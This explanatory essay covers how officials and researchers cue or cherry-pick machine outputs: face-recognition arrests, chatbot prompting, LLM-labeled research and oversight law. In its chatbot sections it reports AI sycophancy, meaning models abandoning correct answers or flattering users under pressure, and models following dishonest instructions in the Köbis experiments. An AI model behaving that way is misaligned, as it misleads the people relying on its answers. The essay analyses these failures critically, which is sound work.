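### A witness who chose someone else

The evidence of steering is better in the case of Christopher Gatlin, because an officer's body camera recorded the lineup. In December 2020, two men beat Michael Feldman, a security guard, on a train platform near St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. Months later, detective Matthew Shute ran a blurry still of one attacker through face recognition software. A hood and a surgical mask partly hid the man's face. The software returned several names, and Shute built a case against Gatlin.

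Feldman narrowed six photos to two, put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to the other man. The detectives did not immediately accept his choice. When Feldman became unsure, another detective, Matthew Welle, encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then chose Gatlin, and Welle said "Okay!" and told him to sign the photo.

The search led the detectives to suspect Gatlin, and they then cued Feldman to confirm their suspicion. They kept his second answer and ignored his first, which is selective reporting. The Post reports that Feldman's statement was the only evidence against Gatlin when police filed their complaint, in which they wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024, a judge watched the video and threw out the identification, remarking that the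 detective had been "over zealous" to solve the crime. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

### Why the witness adds so little

A properly run lineup would have prevented Welle's coaching. But face recognition finds people who look like the culprit, and even in a proper lineup a witness may pick one of them because of the resemblance. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells told the Post.

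Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his looks, the witness might pick him 5% of the time. The witness's choice then has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12. If software instead selected him as the best lookalike among 250,000 mugshots, roughly the number in the St. Louis system, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and the ratio falls to 60/50, or 1.2.

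| How police found the suspect | Chance of guilt before the lineup | Likelihood ratio of the witness's choice | Chance of guilt after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason unrelated to looks | 20% | 12 | 75% |
| A face search | 20% | 1.2 | 23% |

The percentages are invented, and real lookalikes will vary. But a judge who doesn't know about the search will give the witness's choice the weight in the top row.

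### "Advised by a credible source"

Washington Post reporters asked more than 100 police departments for records of their facial recognition searches (*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, 2024). Thirty departments supplied incident reports and arrest warrants, covering more than 1,000 cases over four years. Officers often wrote that they had identified someone "through investigative means" or credited a witness or another officer with the identification. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, wrote that they had learned a suspect's name "by utilization of investigative databases".

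In Louisiana, a detective swore that "a credible source" had advised him to look at Quran Reid, a man from Atlanta accused of buying purses with stolen credit cards. The source was face recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail in 2022 before his lawyer pointed out that he had a mole on his face and the man in the picture did not.

Miami police ran 2,500 face recognition searches in four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used the software. Miami police said that some searches had other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media account, so not every undisclosed search was used to identify someone. The 30 departments had publicly acknowledged using face recognition and agreed to release records, so they may not be typical.

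Some of these omissions were deliberate. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result. A deputy chief said the department would reveal the source if someone asked in a criminal case, but a defendant who doesn't know about the search is unlikely to ask.

Officials in the humanities grants case attributed their own choices to a machine, while these police reports present a machine's result as a human identification. Both practices make scrutiny harder because they lead people to ask the wrong questions. Someone told that ChatGPT chose the grants may examine ChatGPT's accuracy and overlook the prompt. A lawyer told about a credible source will ask who it was and whether they had a grudge, when the useful questions are how clear the probe image was and who else was on the candidate list.

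### New Jersey and Detroit

In *State v. Arteaga*, a New Jersey appeals court ruled on what a defendant can demand once he knows that police ran a face recognition search. New York police had run the search for colleagues in New Jersey, who then charged Francisco Arteaga with the 2019 armed robbery of a phone store. Police had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). Arteaga asked for 13 items, including the original and edited probe images, the candidate list, the examiner's notes and qualifications, the error rates and the software's source code. A judge refused the request, but the appeals court reversed that decision in an opinion by Mawla (2023).

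New York's police still declined to hand over the information. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and Arteaga, who had by then spent four years in jail, pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery. He maintains his innocence and told the Post he took the plea to get back to his two children. The ruling improved his bargaining position, but he never got to test the match.

Detroit's rules came from the Williams lawsuit. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city paid Williams $300,000. The city also agreed to new police policies that a federal court can enforce until June 2028. The settlement addresses most of what went wrong in his case and is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

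- Police may not arrest someone, or request a warrant, on the strength of a match alone or a match plus a lineup.
- They need independent evidence against a suspect before holding a photo lineup at all.
- The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
- Any warrant request must include the search report, which shows the probe and gives the number of other photos of the same person in the database.

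Another rule bars police from putting the photo returned by the search in the lineup. This rule would have done little for Williams, because Bussa used a different photo of him and the witness still picked him. The requirement for independent evidence is the important safeguard, because police must then have a reason besides looks to suspect the person. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls a lineup without such evidence "rigged".

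Detroit's police ran about 100 face recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to figures the department gave BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Only one of the 2025 searches produced a lead. The department also said it had finished auditing past arrests, as the settlement required, but it did not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

### "Only a lead"

Several departments told the Post that they never arrest anyone on a match alone and therefore don't have to disclose the match. Pflugerville's spokeswoman said that detectives use many tools and databases and do not normally list them all in a report. The departments' argument is reasonable if the later evidence doesn't depend on the suspect's looks. After the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, for example, investigators who had used face recognition also gathered phone location data and social media posts,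 which would probably have exposed a false match.

For its 2025 investigation, the Post identified 75 departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested at least one person without independent evidence, mostly against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

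Telling officers that a match is only a lead has not prevented this. The report naming Williams included that warning in bold capitals, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Detroit made the warning official policy by the end of 2019, but in 2023 its police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. The ACLU of Maryland wrote in a letter to Maryland's state police that officers had received similar warnings in most known wrongful arrests.

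New Jersey prosecutors made the "only a lead" argument in *Miles*, a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched video recorded nearby, recognized a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photo through face recognition and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles, although one search had ranked him eighth out of ten candidates. The top five results of another search were all photos of him.

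Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend later picked him out in images from before the shooting. In the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion*, prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because the informant's tip would have led police to these witnesses anyway. The women knew Miles well and were much less likely than Feldman to confuse him with a lookalike. However, they could only say that he had been nearby, and nobody identified him as the gunman.

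In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ruled that prosecutors must disclose which software police used and how they used it, including the original probe, any edited copies and the photos that matched. Fasciale reasoned that this information could help Miles challenge the identifications, question the investigation and point to other possible culprits, even if prosecutors never mentioned the search at trial. The court declined to make disclosure of all 13 items in *Arteaga* automatic, and said Miles could get the source code only if he showed a specific need for it. It added that a fair trial will require at least basic information about the search in most cases. The state's attorney general had already conceded that disclosing such information was prudent.

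That decision binds only New Jersey. At least 15 states now restrict or regulate face recognition, according to BridgeDetroit, but the Post counted only seven in January 2025 that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose its use. People are still suing over arrests. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps of Tennessee, who had spent about six months in jail, sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million in September 2026.

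In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit proceed against a detective in Florence, where the Post had found four arrests without independent corroboration. Alain Vizcay Osorio says the detective relied solely on a face match to arrest him for check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge refused the detective immunity at this stage and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That principle will be hard to apply when police write only that someone "has been identified", because a judge cannot tell from the report that the conclusion came from AI.

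## Leading questions to chatbots and the choice among their answers

A chatbot user can get a different answer by rewording the question or asking it again, whereas New York detectives had to find another photograph to get a different result from a face search.

### Why chatbots are easy to cue

A chatbot's language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step the model calculates how probable every possible next word is, given the question and the answer so far, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Every word of the question can therefore affect the answer, including a hint that a careful human expert would try to ignore.

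Because of the random picks, the same question can also produce different answers. If "Yes" has a 70% chance of being the first word, about three runs in ten will begin with a different word. The explanation that follows tends to support whichever word came first, so it may sound just as confident when "Yes" had a 51% chance as when it had a 99% chance.

Training also pushes chatbots to agree with users. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the ones people choose. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model becomes more likely to agree with them. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, fitting an answer to the user's apparent views rather than to the facts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said a new training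 signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem.

People's preferences may not be the only reason models agree with users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests models at successive stages of training, including "base" models that have only learned to continue text. A base model might agree with users just because people who write "I think it's X" often get agreement in reply. More capable models don't necessarily agree less. A review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early tests in which larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones did.

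Many chatbots now keep information about a user from earlier conversations, and that information can cue an answer even when the question doesn't. An operator who has spent a week discussing a suspect with a chatbot could ask a neutral question and still get a cued answer, and a saved copy of the question would show no sign of the cue.

### How often models give way

Sycophancy is hard to measure because a model should change its answer when the user is right. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. The chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases, mostly for the better. They went from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. The second figure understates how readily the chatbots abandoned correct answers, because the total includes cases where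 the first answer was wrong. Developers have since replaced all three models.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers 14 models and 42,000 questions with checkable answers, and compares the models' responses when the user gives no opinion, a correct one or an incorrect one. Users' opinions affected every model, whatever its size. How readily a model followed an opinion was separate from how much the phrasing of that opinion affected it, so a model that keeps its answer when a user says "I think the answer is X" may still change it when the user phrases the same claim differently.

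A determined operator needs only one phrasing to work. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) takes questions that a model reliably answers correctly, even after the researchers swap the options, and measures the share on which at least one wrong opinion changes the answer. In all three models tested, this share was higher when the user pressed the point over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Repeated attempts can matter even if each is unlikely to succeed. If each of three wrong opinions had an independent 10% chance of changing an answer, at least one would succeed on about 27% of questions.

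*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. "I believe this man is in a gang" is therefore a stronger cue than "Is this man in a gang?" The paper also cites research in which sycophantic answers made users more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. An operator who has cued a chatbot may sincerely believe its answer, as von Osten sincerely believed in his horse.

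For ELEPHANT, a test introduced in 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models accounts of moral conflicts, written from one side and then from the other. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong. An answer that would have been the same either way is no evidence of who is right (its likelihood ratio is 1), but an official who described the dispute only once would have no reason to suspect this.

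### One question in two wordings

Operators can ask a chatbot a leading question and then choose among its answers. Suppose a licensing official suspects that a music venue has a pattern of violence, and pastes a year of incident reports into a chatbot. A neutral question would be "Do these reports show a pattern of violence? Answer yes or no, and explain." A leading question would be "I think these reports show a clear pattern of violence. Can you confirm that?"

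In this example, there is a 30% chance that the pattern is real before anyone consults the chatbot. The neutral question gets a "yes" in 80% of runs if the pattern is real and in 20% if it isn't. For the loaded question, those rates are 95% and 60%. The official asks either once or five times, and after asking five times keeps one "yes" and deletes the other answers.

| What the official does | Chance of a "yes" to show if the pattern is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance the pattern is real, given the "yes" |
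|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the neutral question once | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| Asks the loaded question once | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 40% |
| Asks the neutral question five times, keeps a "yes" | over 99.9% | 67% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Asks the loaded question five times, keeps a "yes" | over 99.9% | 99% | 1.01 | 30% |

With these numbers, choosing among five answers to a fair question does about as much damage as asking an unfair one. An official who does both will almost certainly get a "yes", so the answer is worthless as evidence. In all four cases, the file would contain a fluent paragraph that begins with "Yes" and mentions real incidents.

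As with the drug detector, a full report could have reversed the conclusion. One "yes" and four "no" answers to the neutral question would have lowered the chance of a pattern from 30% to less than 1%.

That last figure is too strong for a real chatbot, because it depends on the five runs being independent. If a model misreads an ambiguous report once, it will probably misread it in most runs. This also limits what the official can gain by asking again. If the model nearly always answers "no", the official is more likely to get a "yes" by changing the wording or using another model.

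### Choosing the model and the prompt in research

Social scientists face a similar temptation when they use language models to label thousands of texts, such as posts that may contain hate speech. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 posts by supporters of each of two parties. With one prompt, the model labels 10% of each group's posts as hateful. A second prompt tells the model to count sarcastic insults, which one party's supporters use more often, and that party's share rises to 14% while the other's stays at 10%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the researcher has a publishable finding. Both prompts look reasonable, but the researcher reports only the second in the article.

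Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and a range of prompts, used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. A poor choice could create an effect that wasn't there, hide a real one or reverse its direction. The table gives the share of hypotheses for which at least one permitted choice led to a wrong conclusion, and the share for which at least one led to the right one.

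| What the researcher may choose | Wrong conclusion available | Right conclusion available |
|---|---|---|
| Any model and any prompt | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Any top model and any prompt | 66.5% | 95.1% |
| A top model, if at least two prompts give the result | 56.7% | 91.9% |
| Any prompt, if at least two top models give the result | 58.4% | 92.0% |

A researcher free to choose the model and prompt could reach either conclusion about almost any hypothesis. Using only the best models helped considerably, removing far more wrong conclusions than right ones. Requiring a second prompt or model to give the same result helped less than one might expect, because a researcher who has tried many combinations can often find two that agree on the wrong conclusion and present the second as a check on the first.

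These percentages describe what someone could do, not what researchers usually do. Honest researchers would also make many mistakes, since Baumann and colleagues found that even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three. A wrong finding based on a model's labels is therefore poor evidence that anyone deliberately sought it. A list of the prompts the researcher tried and abandoned would be better evidence.

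Studies of sycophancy have the same weakness. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how sensitive sycophancy is to wording, uses a judge based on GPT-4 to decide whether each open-ended answer endorses the user's framing. A different judge, or the same judge with different instructions, could change the measured rate of sycophancy.

### Vague goals

An operator may find it more comfortable to give a machine a goal and leave the details to it than to ask for a particular answer. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling task in which people earned more for reporting higher numbers. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

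Other participants had a machine report for them. Some had to give it explicit rules for which number to report for each roll, and about three-quarters of them stayed honest. Others only set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and 12% to 16% of them stayed honest. Cheating rose whether participants had chosen to delegate the task or had no choice.

Participants who wanted to cheat by giving rules had to tell the machine explicitly to report a six when the die showed a one, while those who set a goal could move a dial toward profit without stating the lie. Some participants may not have realized that the machine could increase profit only by misreporting. If so, misunderstanding would partly explain the dishonest reports that the dial produced, although a real operator who sets a vague goal could make the same mistake.

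In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a language model or another person. The models were far more likely than people to follow fully dishonest instructions. A clerk whose boss asks for a false report may refuse or complain, which gives the boss a reason to be careful. However, the stakes were small, and the participants had no earlier decision to defend. The experiments show that vagueness makes it easier to ask for a dishonest result, but they did not measure how often officials use vague requests to justify decisions they have already made.

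### The humanities grants

Justin Fox's prompt about the humanities grants was vague in much the same way, but it asked a question and didn't state an opinion, which is the usual trigger for sycophancy. The evidence about wording suggests that his question should have produced less agreement than a statement such as "I think this is DEI". The bias came mainly from the words "at all", which set a low bar.

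Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reports that DOGE canceled the grant after ChatGPT flagged it as DEI. Better air conditioning protects a collection, and museums often describe their collections as open to a diverse public, so someone determined to connect the grant to DEI could do so. A standard that low would cover nearly every building open to visitors.

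The government canceled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025, according to SDNY Blog. Fox asked ChatGPT about 1,162 projects. Even if all of them lost their funding, ChatGPT's answers to Fox cannot explain the other 200-plus cancellations.

ChatGPT's answers also weren't the reason given to grantees. The termination letters did not mention ChatGPT and gave the reason as moving the agency's funding in a new direction to further the president's agenda. The chatbot was offered as an explanation only in court. Judge McMahon rejected that explanation and ruled that the mass termination was unconstitutional and beyond the officials' legal powers. SDNY Blog quotes her finding that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority over the selection and termination of NEH grants".

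Fox shaped the output, and the government offered it as an explanation after someone sued, which meets two of the three conditions for using a machine to justify a prior decision. The first condition is in doubt, because officials may not have decided each project's fate before reading ChatGPT's answer. The projects for which ChatGPT answered "No" would be better evidence on this than anyone's testimony. If DOGE canceled them about as often as the others, the answers made little difference. If most of them survived, the answers affected who lost money, however poor the question was. Officials could also have accepted each "Yes" and looked for another reason to cancel whenever they got a "No".

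### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

In the second case, an AI output played a much smaller part, and the people who received it did not know it came from a machine. On November 6, 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament that Birmingham City Council had decided to exclude them. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2026), the council followed the advice of its safety advisory group, a panel of local bodies, which had acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police.

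The order of events comes from two official inquiries. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, gave preliminary findings in a letter to Mahmood, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The MPs on the Home Affairs Committee then examined recordings and correspondence for their report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
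|---|---|
| October 1 | West Midlands Police discussed Maccabi's November 2024 match in Amsterdam with Dutch police |
| October 7 | Police briefed the advisory group |
| October 8 | The police commander recommended that the group review whether away fans should attend |
| October 9 | The group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for having no away fans |
| October 10 | The commander replied with claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
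| October 16 | The group advised giving Maccabi's supporters no tickets |
| October 24 | Police gave the group a written report that included a match that never took place |

Cooke found that the force's early plans reflected a genuine wish to accommodate the visiting fans, and that it turned to a ban after meeting Dutch police and reading official Dutch reports. The Home Affairs Committee also accepted that police had intelligence of high local tension, including a call for some people in Birmingham to "arm themselves".

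Once police favored a ban, the evidence they presented became more one-sided. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the force's choice and how strongly it argued for that choice. Officers had spoken to police in the Netherlands but apparently not in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. They consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after making their recommendation. An officer threw away the handwritten notes of the Dutch meeting after turning them into an email, so nobody can now check the notes.

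The report of October 24 contained at least eight errors. One was its reference to a match between Maccabi and West Ham on November 9, 2023. The other seven made the disorder in Amsterdam, or the fans' part in it, sound worse than the evidence supported. For example, the report accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said the person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter. It also said several officers had been injured, but the Dutch had recorded only one injured officer, who had hearing loss.

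If careless errors were as likely to understate the danger as to exaggerate it, all seven would exaggerate it only once in 128 times. That calculation is rough because the errors were connected, and inspectors may have noticed exaggerations more easily. Still, the pattern fits Cooke's finding of bias better than it fits carelessness.

People introduced most of the bias themselves. The commander's letter of October 10 put the number of Dutch police in Amsterdam at 2,000, which matched the force's records, but the report two weeks later put it at 5,000. Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

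### What Copilot contributed

The West Ham match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. Guildford first told MPs that it came from "social media scraping". On January 6, 2026, he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee found that staff had used Copilot without authorization and had not initially told him, so it concluded that he had not deliberately misled MPs.

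Newspapers gave the match a lot of attention, but it can't have caused the original ban, because the advisory group first heard of it eight days after making its decision. The only claim in the sentence Cooke quotes is that the match took place, which is not a reason to exclude anyone. A previous visit to London without serious trouble would, if anything, have been an argument for letting the fans in.

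More importantly, the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about the violence in Amsterdam had also originated in a Copilot query. Some of the AI material was already in the letter of October 10, which police sent after they had expressed a preference but before the group made its decision. Cooke notes that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the meeting on October 16, but that the commanders would have had them in mind.

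If the staff member ran the search before October 8, false claims from Copilot may have helped persuade the force that a ban was necessary, which would be closer to automation bias. If the search came after the chair asked for a clearer rationale, it may have been an attempt to support a position the force already held.

The report of October 24 largely meets the first condition of the three-part test. Police wrote it after the advisory group had made its decision and the public had criticized that decision. The group's chair did call the new meeting "a wholly fresh consideration", so the decision was formally open again. But the Home Affairs Committee took the view that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

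On the evidence so far, the Copilot output itself does not meet the other two conditions. Neither inquiry describes anyone rewording a question until Copilot gave a useful answer, or discarding answers that favored the fans. Police also presented the claims as facts about football and policing rather than as a machine's findings, so they gained nothing from a computer's apparent neutrality. The record shows careless use of AI in a biased argument for a ban, but not that anyone used AI to justify the ban.

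Mahmood's summary was stronger than Cooke's findings. She told MPs that the force "sought only the evidence to support their desired position", as Carey (2026) reports in *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. Cooke found no sign that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced any individual officer, and he attributed the imbalance in the force's public statements to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion. But his role was to inspect the force, not to investigate individual misconduct.

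The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which is responsible for that investigation, said in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. This is an allegation of negligence, and the IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. It also said that the October 24 briefing "underpinned" the ban, which can be true only of the renewed decision, because the earlier one was made on October 16.

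The force has since barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report recommended that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI. A declaration would have given the group in Birmingham reason to check the West Ham match, but it would not have revealed what the staff member typed. The staff member could have asked a fair question, such as "When did Maccabi Tel Aviv last play in England?", and happened to get a false answer. A prompt such as "Find examples of violence by Maccabi fans" would have left out any evidence on the other side, even if every example had been true.

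## Rules that rely on people to pass on what a machine says

A duty to declare AI use, like the one inspectors proposed after the Birmingham match, works only if the person who used the AI reports its answer honestly. Most rules on automated decisions also depend on *faithful relay*, which means that the operator passes on the whole output, unaltered, whether or not it is welcome. Lawmakers have worried more about people who trust the output too much than about people who misreport it.

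Existing rules do far more about officials who approve whatever the software recommends than about those who use its output selectively. A selective official decides first, then cites the software's risk score if it supports the decision and leaves it out of the file if it doesn't.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, asylum, courts, hiring and lending. Duties for systems in these fields were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and set a start date of August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

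Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the article does not mention the habit of using a system only when it agrees with them. Overseers may disregard an output "in any particular situation", and Article 14 does not make them give a reason. That freedom protects people from bad outputs, but it also lets officials discard any output that conflicts with a decision they have already made.

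The article is stricter about face recognition and other ways of identifying people at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. They confirm only matches, so they don't check a search that fails to match the suspect.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organizations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These articles come closest to exposing an official who reports results selectively, because a log could show that the official ran five searches and reported only one. But the logs are mainly meant for identifying malfunctions and other risks, and neither article requires anyone to compare what the system returned with what the official reported.

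Article 12 lists the minimum that a log must contain for identification at a distance, including the time of each use, the database, the people who checked the result, and "the input data for which the search has led to a match". Suppose police search with six stills of a robber and only the sixth produces a match. A log that met the minimum would show six searches but might not keep the first five stills, which a defense lawyer would want to see.

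Article 26 also has two provisions for operators. An organization that controls the input must make sure it is relevant to the system's purpose, which would seem to rule out searching for a thief with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson. Police who search recorded footage for a face must document each use in the police file. An American detective's practice of crediting a match to "a credible source" would break that rule in the EU after December 2027.

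### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them significantly. The UK's data protection regulator advised that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person has merely "rubber-stamped" it (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

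In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to companies that supply scores for others to use. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked how SCHUFA had scored her, but it would not reveal how it weighted the factors. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender alone would have made a decision, and only the agency could explain the score.

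The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. This is good evidence that lenders relied on the scores. As with judges and risk scores, though, some of the agreement could come from lenders looking at the same missed payments as SCHUFA.

### A score that "supported" the sentence

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis described using a risk score much as a selective official would. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included Loomis's COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

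The judge, Scott Horne, refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and risk tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement. When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, Horne said that the other factors had already pointed to prison and that the court then "went to the COMPAS as an instrument, basically, that supported that evaluation". He added that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score.

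The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) because Horne had given the score little or no weight. Judges may consider COMPAS, but it must not be the deciding factor, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also warn judges of reasons to trust them less, for example that the company keeps its formula secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population.

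But if a high score supports a finding, a low score must count against it, and Judge Horne did not say how a low score would have affected the sentence. Loomis's record may have been bad enough that no score could have changed the sentence, in which case Horne did nothing wrong by ignoring it. The score was still weaker support than it seemed, because COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file, which Horne had already considered. Horne gave his explanation when admitting that the score had mattered might have meant sentencing Loomis again, so it is weak evidence of whether he made the decision before reading the score.

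Shirley Abrahamson, another justice, agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. This would make it harder to cite a score in passing. But the duty would apply only when a judge considered a score, so a judge who left out an unwelcome score without mentioning it would probably not have to explain why.

### The federal "principal basis" test

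*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) is a White House budget office memorandum for US federal agencies, known as M-25-21. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, ensure human oversight, and offer people a human review or appeal where appropriate. They had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the tool, unless an agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

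The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including assessing individuals' risk and identifying suspects in law enforcement. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing for a particular tool. Operators must learn to "interpret and act on" the output, but the safeguards do not require them to report outputs they chose not to act on.

The rules affect the two officials differently.

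| Rule | Deferential official | Selective official |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Learns about automation bias and can override | Can override without explaining why |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Leaves a log that matches the file | Leaves a log that may show what the file omits |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May have made an automated decision | Has usually made a human decision |
| *Loomis* | Must find independent reasons | Already has independent reasons |
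| M-25-21 | Triggers the safeguards by relying on the output | May not trigger them, having relied on something else |

Only the logs could expose the selective official, and only if someone checks them.

### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules often fail even when officials are deferential. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, because people tend to follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer does not reliably help, and can make people trust wrong answers more.

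Green's larger complaint is that these rules legitimize tools that governments should not use. If a tool is inaccurate or unfair, an agency should fix it or give it up, but a promise of human oversight lets the agency adopt it anyway. When something goes wrong, managers and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

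Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may inform only sentences the judge would have imposed anyway. The contradiction is real in the court's defense of Loomis's own sentence, but less so in its general rule. Bradley lets judges use scores to divert low-risk people from prison and to set conditions of supervision, so a score could change those decisions without being the only reason for them.

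The best reply to Green is that imperfect oversight can still be better than none. In Dane County, judges made fewer errors on their own than they would have by always following the Public Safety Assessment. Green also cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes that would otherwise have affected families. Green gives examples of officials hiding behind oversight, but there is no comparison with what the same governments would have done without an oversight rule. They might have used the same tools with nobody able to intervene.

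This reply defends oversight, but it does not justify adopting a bad tool. Green also opposes leaving algorithms unsupervised, and would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. These requirements would probably have stopped some of the worst tools, but they would do less to stop an official from misusing a good tool by applying it selectively after the public has approved it.

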